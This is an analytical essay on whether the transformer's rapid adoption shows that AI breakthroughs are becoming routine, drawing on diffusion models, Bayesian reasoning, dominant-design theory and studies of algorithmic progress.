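# Does the Spread of the Transformer Mean That AI Breakthroughs Are Becoming Routine?

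## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

The transformer is a design for neural networks, which are layered statistical models that learn patterns from examples. Eight researchers working at Google introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which reported better translations than any earlier system, using a fraction of the computation for training. Other researchers soon applied the design to the rest of language processing, image recognition and speech recognition. Most leading general-purpose AI models are now transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science.

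It is easy to read this history as a sign that AI turns out big ideas at a great rate. Written as steps, the inference is:

1. The transformer spread through most of AI within a few years.
2. So fast a spread is the mark of a field in which fundamental advances come easily.
3. Therefore more advances of that size are likely soon.

Hardly anyone disputes that the transformer spread fast. The argument depends on whether fast spread is a sign of easy invention, and on an unstated assumption that whatever made invention easy around 2017 still holds. The conclusion could be true even if the argument is bad. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has bet that researchers can find another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor, and that bet does not rest on adoption. Marcus quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs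 beyond mere scaling* and takes it as an admission that the present approach falls short.

The rival view accepts the fast spread and denies that it says much about invention:

1. A method spreads when it works on many tasks and other people can copy it.
2. One such method can spread everywhere whether the next one is two years away or thirty.
3. Therefore the reach of the transformer is consistent with rare, abrupt invention.

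AI papers are being published at an ever faster rate, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask whether new ideas are displacing old ones, given that a single architecture, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. In their view, the transformer's success might even be a sign that new ideas are slow to replace old ones.

A third position makes the dispute less urgent. It holds that language models still improve as developers use more computing power, and that nobody needs a replacement while this lasts. Progress may then continue without any breakthrough. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), adding that if the improvement stalls, the big laboratories will try the alternatives they already have until one works. Better AI systems next year would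 therefore fit all three positions, and readers would have to look at where the improvement came from to distinguish between them.

### Invention and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often lump together as "progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of an invention, the AI code editor as a product built on it, and people who make simple apps with such tools as early adopters.

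These stages can be years apart. The transformer dates from 2017, and ChatGPT, which Alexander counts as its first commercial success, came five years later, after a long period of building larger models. Diffusion can also move quickly in one area and hardly begin in another. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting criminal or insurance risk. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers.

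They are mainly interested in firms and the public. The transformer first spread among researchers, so it makes sense for "diffusion" to include the spread of an existing method to more laboratories and tasks as well as to more users. An adoption curve plots this spread over time, but the claim under test is about invention.

### What the transformer changed

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, chiefly the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes text one word at a time, keeping a running summary of the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. It computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the current word.

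In the sentence "The keys that the landlord left with the neighbours were missing," the network must retain the subject "keys" through seven further updates of its summary to predict "were" rather than "was". In a long document, it may have to retain information through thousands of updates. The network also cannot compute step 500 until it has finished step 499, which slows training because the chips used for it get their speed from doing many calculations at once. Developers could process several texts in parallel, but they ran out of memory when the texts were long.

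Attention removes the chain. For every position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it may draw on, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

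where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values for all positions. The product QKᵀ holds every match score, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Dividing by √dₖ, the square root of the length of a key, stops the scores from growing so large that learning slows to a crawl. In the example, the position just before "were" can draw on "keys" directly, in one step.

The formula can be calculated for every position at once, because no position needs the result from an earlier one. The whole text is known in advance during training, so the network can practise predicting every word in parallel, with a mask that hides the later words from each position. A finished model still writes its answers one piece at a time. An LSTM layer needs a number of consecutive steps proportional to the length of the text, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. However, the number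 of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the length, so doubling the text quadruples the attention work.

Attention is older than the transformer. Earlier translation systems used it with recurrent networks, and in 2017 Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention but removed the recurrence. How much of their design was new is therefore partly a matter of judgement, which makes it hard to count inventions.

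### Compute, loss and data

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The original transformer paper shows why it matters. On an English-to-German test, the smaller of the paper's two transformers scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The best earlier entry, a combination of several models, had scored 26.4 with about 23 times as many. On English-to-French, the smaller transformer did worse than its predecessors and only the larger one beat them, so the compute a method saves depends on the task.

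Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages in training today. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data, and a language model does this by predicting each next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly with further examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training includes reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers.

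Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives some probability to the piece that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If that probability is always one half, the loss is about 0.69, and if it is always one tenth, the loss is about 2.3. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale. Losses can be compared only between models tested on the same text, cut into pieces in the same way.

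Researchers at the AI laboratories are still debating how much loss captures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the many other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A breakthrough in post-training could therefore change what AI systems can do without changing the loss.

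The three inputs to progress are compute, data and algorithms (the design of the network and the way developers train it). Better algorithms or better data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 3 means that a third of the compute now suffices. The trend is usually called "algorithmic progress", a term that Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group, calls "probably a bit of a misnomer" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Epoch AI's page *AI software progress* also counts improvements in data quality as algorithmic progress, so a laboratory could show such progress just by cleaning up its training text.

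### What counts as a breakthrough

Here, a breakthrough is a new method that either does what older methods could not do at any practical cost, or cuts the cost of a result to about a tenth or less. The arrival rate is the average number of breakthroughs per year.

The threshold of ten is a convention, and two people who agree on every fact about the last decade could still disagree about whether breakthroughs are routine if they choose different thresholds. Mixture-of-experts, a technique now common in large models, is an example. It splits parts of the network into many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so the network can grow without a matching increase in computation per word. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that it reduces training compute by a factor of at most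 about 2. They took this figure from earlier comparisons, some of which found clearly smaller savings, and they allow that newer versions may do better at larger scale. With a threshold of 1.5, mixture-of-experts probably counts as a breakthrough, along with other improvements of its size. With a threshold of 10, it counts only as a useful refinement, and the rate of breakthroughs is lower.

There is some reason to prefer the higher bar. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that pace, a twofold saving equals roughly six months of compute growth, so a developer could get the same result by waiting. A tenfold saving equals about twenty months of growth, which is harder to dismiss.

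Even so, the transformer does not meet the threshold on every measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to past language models and estimated that the transformer's contribution was equivalent to about 7 times as much compute. The paper also cites an earlier comparison on English-to-French translation that found a 61-fold gain, but that comparison used a 2014 system as its baseline, so the figure may include three years of other improvements. If 7 is right, the transformer qualifies only if it made possible what was previously impractical, which is a looser test on which people can reasonably disagree.

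### Why the answer matters

How often breakthroughs happen matters most to forecasters who think today's methods won't be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human mind can do). They believe it requires a new paradigm, so they can't estimate when it will arrive without some idea of how often new paradigms appear.

A reader also needs to know what breakthroughs depend on. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that training compute may not keep growing at its present rate through 2030. In their model, spending on compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows that progress too. If big ideas arrived at a steady rate regardless of budget, the same slowdown would change the forecast much less.

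The claim matters for policy, most clearly for current proposals to slow, or "pace", the most advanced AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes sense if progress comes from large training runs and large experiments, but it would miss any tenfold improvement that came from a few small experiments.

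Pachocki would instead base shared safety standards partly on loss. In Kaplan's description, each laboratory would commit not to pass a given limit on loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. One reaction collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that loss suits this purpose better than compute, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would catch a breakthrough in pretraining however little compute it used, but it could miss one in reinforcement learning.

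More efficient methods also change who can build powerful systems. Ho describes the worry that if efficiency gains are large and easy to copy, then soon after the leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 2024 study of algorithmic progress, described the same effect more favorably in a summary from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, saying that each year more people gain access to levels of performance that were out of reach.

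## What does the fast spread of a method tell us about how often new ones appear?

The speed of the transformer's takeover is clearest in language research. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) had a language model read the abstracts of thousands of computational linguistics papers and record which kind of network each paper used. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM fell from a peak of 43% of papers on modelling text in 2016 to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from 0% to 47%. The shares are rough because abstracts leave a lot out, but misread abstracts are very unlikely to explain such a large change.

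Other fields adopted the transformer within about five years. In 2020 Google researchers adapted it to images by cutting each picture into patches and treating the patches like words. Researchers published well over 17,000 papers on these vision transformers in 2022, according to *AI's Eyes Evolve*, a review by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late in 2020 DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structure and is built around a variant of the transformer. DeepLearning.AI's *Transformer Takeover* lists speech recognition and drug discovery among the transformer's uses in 2021. Robotics followed in 2022 with DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer that could play video games and control a robot arm.

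It's much easier to forecast the spread of an existing method than to forecast a new one. Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, two investors who wrote an annual survey of the field, predicted in 2020 that transformers would move from language into vision, and VentureBeat reported a year later that Google had made the prediction come true. Their State of AI Report (2021) described the transformer as an emerging general-purpose architecture.

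The 2017 paper has more than 150,000 citations. It is the seventh most-cited paper of the century, according to the University of Toronto's *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists*. It ranks third in a count in Nature of the works cited most often by papers published in 2023, with between 9,395 and 19,348 citations depending on the database. First place went to a 2016 paper on image recognition, which introduced a way to train very deep networks. The transformer also uses this method.

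Citations mostly measure use, though, and are a poor guide to novelty. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried the disruption index, a citation measure meant to detect novelty, which rises when later papers cite a work instead of the works it built on. Three versions of the index stayed close to zero throughout the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. BERT, an influential transformer from 2018, scored −0.06. If the index missed the largest change of method in the field's recent history, we shouldn't expect citation data to show how often such changes happen.

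### How one invention produces years of growth

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model of how new products spread, which forecasters still use. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have taken up the product so far. Each year, a fraction of roughly p + qF of the remaining people adopt it. The constant p stands for people who adopt without waiting for anyone else, and qF stands for people who copy existing users, so the pull gets stronger as the product spreads:

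dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Starting from no adopters at all, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

With time in years, typical values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. After 5 years, e^(−0.41 × 5) is about 0.129, so F is 0.871 divided by 2.63, or 33%. After 10 years, F is 81%. New adoptions peak at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is about 6.2 years after launch.

The model contains only one invention, at time zero. Fewer than one in ten of the eventual adopters join in the first two years, and then the total climbs steeply for most of a decade. An observer would see growing excitement, with more new users each year than the last until the seventh year. For a method published in mid-2017, the number of new users would peak in the second half of 2023, when the boom that followed ChatGPT was well under way.

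The model also gives a rough estimate of how unusual the transformer's spread was. If every paper on modelling text is a potential adopter, and the 47% share in 2022 is the level of adoption after five years, then with p held at 0.03, q would have to be about 0.55. That is a little above the usual range of 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that the transformer spread somewhat faster than a typical household appliance. The comparison is rough because one data point can't establish a curve, and a share of papers is only a stand-in for a share of adopters. Even if it holds, fast adoption of the transformer doesn't show that AI breakthroughs are becoming routine, just as the spread of dishwashers doesn't show that kitchen inventions are.

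### Spread as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence that breakthroughs in AI are routine. Suppose also that a method like the transformer would spread fast with probability 90% if breakthroughs are routine, and with probability 80% if they are rare. Bayes' theorem then gives

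P(routine | fast spread) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The credence rises from 20% to 22%. These inputs are illustrative, but only very different ones would change the conclusion. For fast spread to raise the credence to 50%, it would have to be four times as likely if breakthroughs are routine as if they are rare. If it had a 90% chance in the routine case, it could have only about a 22% chance in the rare one.

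That seems much too low, because what made the transformer spread has little to do with when the next invention comes. Google's researchers published the full design and released working code in a public software library. They trained the smaller of their two models in 12 hours on eight graphics chips of a kind that many laboratories already owned, so a modest university group could check the result. The design also turned out to work on almost anything that people could cut into pieces and arrange in a sequence, including sentences, images and proteins.

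People who think breakthroughs are becoming routine can reasonably reply that the conditions that help a method spread also help invention. Free papers, shared code and common hardware let thousands of people easily try out variations, and one of them may find the transformer's successor. I think this is the best argument for linking fast adoption to frequent invention, but it rests on the openness of the field, which people can observe directly. Once they know that papers and code are free, they learn very little more from how fast the transformer spread.

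Fast spread could even be evidence that breakthroughs are rare. If better methods came along every year or two, laboratories might hesitate to rebuild everything around the latest one, or might split between several rivals. A field with one outstanding method and no prospect of another has good reason to converge on it. If we swap the two probabilities, so that fast spread is 80% likely when breakthroughs are routine and 90% likely when they are rare, the credence that they are routine falls from 20% to 18%.

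Minor techniques spread fast too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) ranks AI papers by how soon they reached 25 citations. Among the fastest, at 59 days, is a paper on random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle in each training image so that the network doesn't rely too much on one part of the picture. The true spread was slower, because the paper had circulated as a preprint since 2017 and the count appears to start from its formal publication in 2020. Still, few people would call random erasing a breakthrough, and it spread quickly once people found it useful.

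There is also a selection effect. People discuss the spread of the transformer because it spread, and they rarely plot adoption curves for the many methods that didn't. In *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) reviewed dozens of attempts to replace attention or make it more efficient, and judged that several of the early ones, including Performer and Linformer, are generally no longer competitive. If someone picks an example because it spread fast, it is certain to have spread fast under either hypothesis, so both probabilities in the calculation become 100% and the credence stays at 20%.

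### Dominant designs

Older industries also converged quickly on one design after a big invention. In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, Anderson and Tushman (1990) studied the histories of cement (1888 to 1980), glass (1893 to 1980) and minicomputers (1958 to 1982), and proposed that technologies move through a cycle. A breakthrough, which they call a discontinuity, opens an "era of ferment" in which many versions compete. The industry then settles on one version, the dominant design, and improves it in small steps until another discontinuity restarts the cycle. Anderson and Tushman found that a single standard generally emerged where patents were not an important obstacle.

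The transformer fits much of this pattern. As in the three industries, the version that started the cycle never became the standard. The 2017 model had one half that read the source sentence and another that wrote the translation. In 2018, BERT kept only the reading half and OpenAI's first GPT model kept only the writing half, while other researchers were still publishing strong results with LSTMs. Most large language models came to use only the writing half.

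Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, found a similar pattern in 7.2 million computer science papers. They treated each noun that caught on in abstracts as an idea, and measured what share of ideas were new each year. The share jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and again after the transformer, and it declined after each jump. This fits a burst of ferment followed by small improvements, although nouns are a crude measure. A breakthrough brings new names for its variants and uses, so some of the "new ideas" are probably the original breakthrough spreading.

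If the cycle describes AI, rapid convergence on the transformer is what normally follows a single breakthrough. The theory doesn't include an estimate of how long the quiet period lasts, and three industries would be too few for a reliable one.

Anderson and Tushman expected most of a technology's improvement to come outside the era of small steps, but language models have improved enormously since the laboratories settled on the transformer. Perhaps AI is unusual because small steps on a fixed design can produce large gains when developers multiply the computing power behind them every year. Or perhaps the ferment continued but moved from the design of the network to the way developers train it.

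Which of these is right depends partly on what counts as the design. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the research on dominant designs and found that scholars disagreed about the level at which to identify them. They recommended treating a product as a hierarchy of parts, each with its own cycle. Language models, for example, might use attention for decades while the way they are trained changes fundamentally several times.

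### How long a method reigns

A better test of how often new methods appear is how soon another one replaces the dominant method. The Bass model extends to successive generations of a product, and p and q are usually about the same from one generation to the next. The time between launches therefore affects the old product's decline far more than the speed of its rise. The table below uses the typical values again and assumes that the successor arrives in year 5 and gradually wins over the old method's users.

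| Years after launch | Old method's share if no successor comes | Old method's share if a successor comes in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 81% | 54% |
| 15 | 97% | 18% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 3% |

The two histories are identical for the first five years, the period people usually have in mind when they marvel at the transformer's spread, but they differ sharply later. So if breakthroughs in network design came every few years, the transformer should be visibly declining by now.

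Fichtl and colleagues checked the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. On 2 October 2025, no model in the top 10 was known to use an alternative to standard attention. Across all the site's rankings, the only such model to reach a top 30 was MiniMax-Text-01, which did so once. It mixes standard attention with a form that needs less computation. Other highly ranked models may also use alternatives, since companies often keep the designs of their best models secret.

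By 13 May 2026, models that Fichtl and colleagues class as hybrids had reached the top 5 in the web development ranking and the top 20 in the text ranking. Their examples include DeepSeek-V4 and Google's Gemma 4, which combine full attention with sparse attention, where each position draws on only some of the others. This is a real shift, but these models still use attention and most researchers would still call them transformers, so it would be generous to describe them as the transformer's successor.

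Alternatives to the transformer have done better in small models meant for phones and other devices with little memory. At around 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), RWKV-7, a modern recurrent design, beat comparable transformers on several tests. Between 14 and 70 billion parameters, Fichtl and colleagues considered only Jamba, another hybrid, a realistic competitor.

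To judge how much the transformer's long dominance should change anyone's mind, suppose that "routine" means one breakthrough every two years on average, "rare" means one every fifteen, and breakthroughs arrive at random. The transformer is nine years old, but the last three years shouldn't count for much, because a successor invented in 2024 might still be obscure. In the Bass model, a new method has only 15% of its eventual users after three years. Even Google didn't put a transformer into Google Translate until 2020, and the transformer replaced only half of the recurrent system then.

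That leaves six years in which a successor could have appeared and become obvious. If every breakthrough brought a new architecture, the chance of seeing none in six years would be e^(−3), or 5%, in the routine case and e^(−0.4), or 67%, in the rare case. Seeing none would therefore lower a 20% credence in the routine case to about 2%, whereas fast spread raised it to only 22%.

This calculation assumes that a better architecture would replace the transformer, but it might not, at least for a while. Fichtl and colleagues point out that the software and expertise built up around transformers make switching difficult, so a moderately better design could fail to displace them. A design that cut costs tenfold would be harder to ignore. The transformer's popularity may also draw researchers away from the alternatives, in which case its long dominance would reflect the field's habits as well as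 the difficulty of finding a better design.

### Breakthroughs that leave the architecture alone

The more serious objection is that a breakthrough need not change the architecture. It could be a new way to train a transformer or prepare its data, in which case the transformer would stay dominant however many breakthroughs there were. Lu and colleagues count three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models, which kept the transformer architecture.

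The result depends heavily on what fraction of breakthroughs replace the architecture. If only one in five does, the chance of six years without a replacement is 55% when breakthroughs are routine and 92% when they are rare, and the 20% credence in routine breakthroughs falls only to 13%. The transformer's long dominance is then only weak evidence against routine breakthroughs. Nobody knows the true fraction, and people who disagree about it can draw quite different conclusions from the same nine years.

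Forecasts about the transformer's future are open to the same doubt. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 19 forecasters gave transformers a 98% chance of still leading most language tests on 1 January 2027. A similar market, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, follows a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush with the same end date. It stood at only 64% at one point. One trader gave up a bet against the transformer because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. That trader became more confident in the transformer but no less optimistic about new ideas.

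The same test works only up to a point for training methods, because new ones often add to the old ones without replacing them. Developers who adopted reasoning training kept both pretraining and the transformer. Advances of this kind could therefore appear steadily without ending the transformer's dominance.

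## Have large algorithmic advances come steadily or in rare jumps?

The history of the field shows advances that can't be seen from the transformer's long dominance, because they didn't replace the transformer. The table lists seven advances that account for much of what led to today's language models. "Idea" is the year in which researchers published a method in a form that a modern reader would recognise, and "wide use" is roughly when it became standard in a large part of AI. The second date is a judgement and could shift by several years in some rows.

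| Advance | Main precursors | Idea | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa's method for tracing errors through a calculation (1970), Paul Werbos's thesis (1974) | 1986 | 2013 |
| Deep convolutional networks, later trained on graphics chips | Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980) | 1989 | 2013 |
| LSTM | Simpler recurrent networks of the 1980s | 1997 | 2015 |
| Attention in translation | Recurrent translation networks (2013–14) | 2014 | 2016 |
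| Transformer | Attention without recurrence (2016) | 2017 | 2019 |
| Training on human feedback | Agents that learned from a human trainer's ratings (2008) | 2017 | 2023 |
| Reasoning training | Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (1992), "scratchpads" for intermediate steps (2021) | 2022 | 2025 |

Backpropagation uses the error in a network's output to work out how to adjust every number inside the network. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. To train a model on human feedback, developers ask people to compare its outputs, train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and use those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

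The ideas in the table appeared over 36 years but came into wide use within 12. The first three, backpropagation, convolutional networks and the LSTM, appeared over 11 years, and all became standard between about 2013 and 2015. Dating them by use would make them look like three advances in quick succession, although the ideas were by then 18 to 27 years old.

The delays are shorter in the lower rows, but this is only weak evidence that ideas now catch on faster. An idea from 2017 that needs twenty years to catch on can't be in the table yet, so the recent rows contain only ideas that caught on fast.

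Faster chips and larger datasets probably explain why the old ideas took off together. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland were using graphics chips to train convolutional networks that won image recognition contests, but mostly on small pictures that didn't impress the rest of the field. A year later three researchers in Toronto entered a similar network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, which used more than a million photographs. In an email printed in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, described the method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". He credited its success to very efficient code for graphics chips, which let the team train a model in about a week, and to eight months of trying tricks.

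AlexNet was still a jump, but the size of the jump depends on the measure. The best error rate in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points. AlexNet cut it by a further 9.4 points to 16.4%, nearly four years of progress in one year at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend. The lead is four years if measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if measured by the reciprocal. The trend is based on only two years of data, so none of these figures is reliable.

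Similar models also preceded the transformer. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-wrote the transformer paper. Their network was shallow and could only compare two texts, so it could not translate. Five weeks before the transformer appeared, Facebook researchers published ConvS2S, a translation system that replaced recurrence with convolutions. It scored 25.2 on the English-to-German test, about two points below the smaller transformer, and took about three times as much compute to train.

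Reasoning training is even harder to pin to one date. In 2021 Google researchers trained language models to write out intermediate steps, and early in 2022 others found that large models would do this if the prompt included a few examples. Later that year a method called STaR trained a model on the reasoning it had written that led to right answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of a comparable one in January 2025.

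### Old ideas and new data

The AI researcher Jack Morris argues in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* that new sources of data, rather than new ideas, set the timing of AI breakthroughs. He counts four breakthroughs in modern AI and matches each with a source of data that developers had never used at scale before. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, and transformers learned from web text. Human feedback let models learn from people's judgements, and reasoning training lets them learn from verifiers, which are programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

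Morris thinks the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. He suggests that without the transformer, developers might have trained LSTMs or some other design on the same web text and gotten similar results. His main evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, which, like an LSTM, keeps a running summary of the text, until it performed about as well as a BERT-style transformer trained on the same data. He expects the next big step to come from a new source of data, such as video or robots.

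An earlier essay, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, quantified a similar idea using six AI milestones between 1994 and 2015. On average, the key algorithm was about 18 years old when the milestone was reached, and the key dataset was less than three. Some of this difference is to be expected, because laboratories often collect data when they are ready to use it. Google, for example, gathered the data for its 2005 translation system that same year. The essay also treats a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games as the key dataset for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips, which examined about 200 million positions a second, probably mattered more. A similar comparison might show that breakthroughs follow new hardware as closely as they follow new data.

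ImageNet is a problem for the strong version of the argument, because the contestants of 2010 and 2011 had the pictures too, and the best still mislabelled more than a quarter. The transformer is a bigger problem. Its inventors trained it on the same public collections of translated sentences that rival groups used, so its lead in 2017 can't have come from new data. A year later, OpenAI replaced the transformer in its first GPT model with an LSTM, kept the training text the same, and saw the average score across a set of language tasks fall by 5.6 points. The LSTM had only one layer, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

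Morris has a stronger case for what happened afterwards. Web text clearly contributed a great deal to later models, and other designs could have learned from it. But LSTMs would have been far slower to train on so much text. The transformer made that training practical, so it's hard to separate the design's contribution from the text's.

His last two cases are harder to test. In reasoning training, verifiers supply rewards, and the model learns mostly from text it generated itself. If anything a model can learn from counts as data, then every new training method brings new data by definition. The narrower claim, that most of the ingredients were old, holds up much better.

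### Algorithms outside AI

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) provide a better sample than a handful of famous successes. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. By this standard, the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

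One example is the search for the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to n³ for a list of n numbers. Two improvements over the next two years reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and a fourth algorithm reduced it to n in 1982. For a list of a million numbers, these three improvements cut the work by factors of about a million, 50,000 and 20. No further improvement in the growth rate is possible, because any method has to read the whole list.

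Nearly half of the algorithm families hardly improved, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because new algorithms made previously intractable problems manageable. The median improvement was 15% a year for problems of size one million and 28% for problems of size one billion. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of computer chips with the "large, but infrequent" improvements in algorithms.

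This is the best evidence for rare jumps, but the method favours that result. An algorithm that halves the work without changing how the work grows with the size of the problem doesn't count, so a long series of small savings would look like no progress. Sherry and Thompson also left out algorithms that give approximate answers, which excludes nearly everything neural networks do. They wouldn't have counted the transformer as an improvement on the LSTM either. They exclude savings from parallel work, and attention's total work grows faster with the length of the text than an LSTM's.

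Grace surveyed how well programs performed in logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year for three. Gains from better algorithms were generally 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. Most improvements were small, and they added up to fairly smooth progress.

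Suppose a technology gets ten times better per decade on average. If the gains come as tenfold jumps at random times, about 90% of years will bring no progress. If they come as 10% improvements, also at random times, the technology needs about 24 of them per decade, and only about 9% of years will bring none. Grace found that gains varied a lot from year to year but were rarely zero, which looks much more like the second case. However, the chess and Go figures include gains from faster hardware, which would hide some years without algorithmic progress.

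The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In competitions for programs that solve logic puzzles, Grace found overall gains of 5–15% a year, but some problems took almost as long as they had two years earlier, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. Jumps on separate problems average out to smooth overall progress. Language models also depend on many components, so they could improve smoothly overall even if each component improves in jumps.

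Grace's sample has its own biases. She chose areas where progress was easy to measure, and she warns that some of her examples, especially in physics and planning, came from people who wanted to show off large gains. Smooth trends also predicted later progress poorly. She reported steeply diminishing gains in machine learning and cited a speech researcher who saw error rates for conversation levelling off at 20–50%. By late 2016 Microsoft had reached about 6% on a standard test of telephone conversations. That same year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, far ahead of the one-stone-a-year trend. AI Impacts now notes alongside the survey's findings that machine learning has sped up since.

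*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a much wider search for jumps. Grace and others at AI Impacts extended 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books, as straight lines or exponential curves. They then calculated how many years of ordinary progress each new record represented, the same method they used for AlexNet. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. For example, conventional explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

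About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, and jumps of this size made up 14% of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that people thought were jumpy. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an ordinary trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth is assumed to have been accelerating already. Only two of the trends, image recognition and chess, were about AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

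Several of the jumps had gradual causes. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further almost every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, so the speed record for the crossing jumped in a single day. Neural networks may have followed a similar pattern around 2012. They had been improving for years on small problems, and once they could handle large ones, they quickly overtook the older methods.

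### The dispute over lumpiness

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist argues that most innovation consists of many small advances and occasional bigger ones, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern. He also points out that citations are no more concentrated on a few big papers in one field than in another, so AI research shouldn't depend unusually heavily on big advances. The citation argument is weak because citation measures did badly at detecting the switch to transformers.

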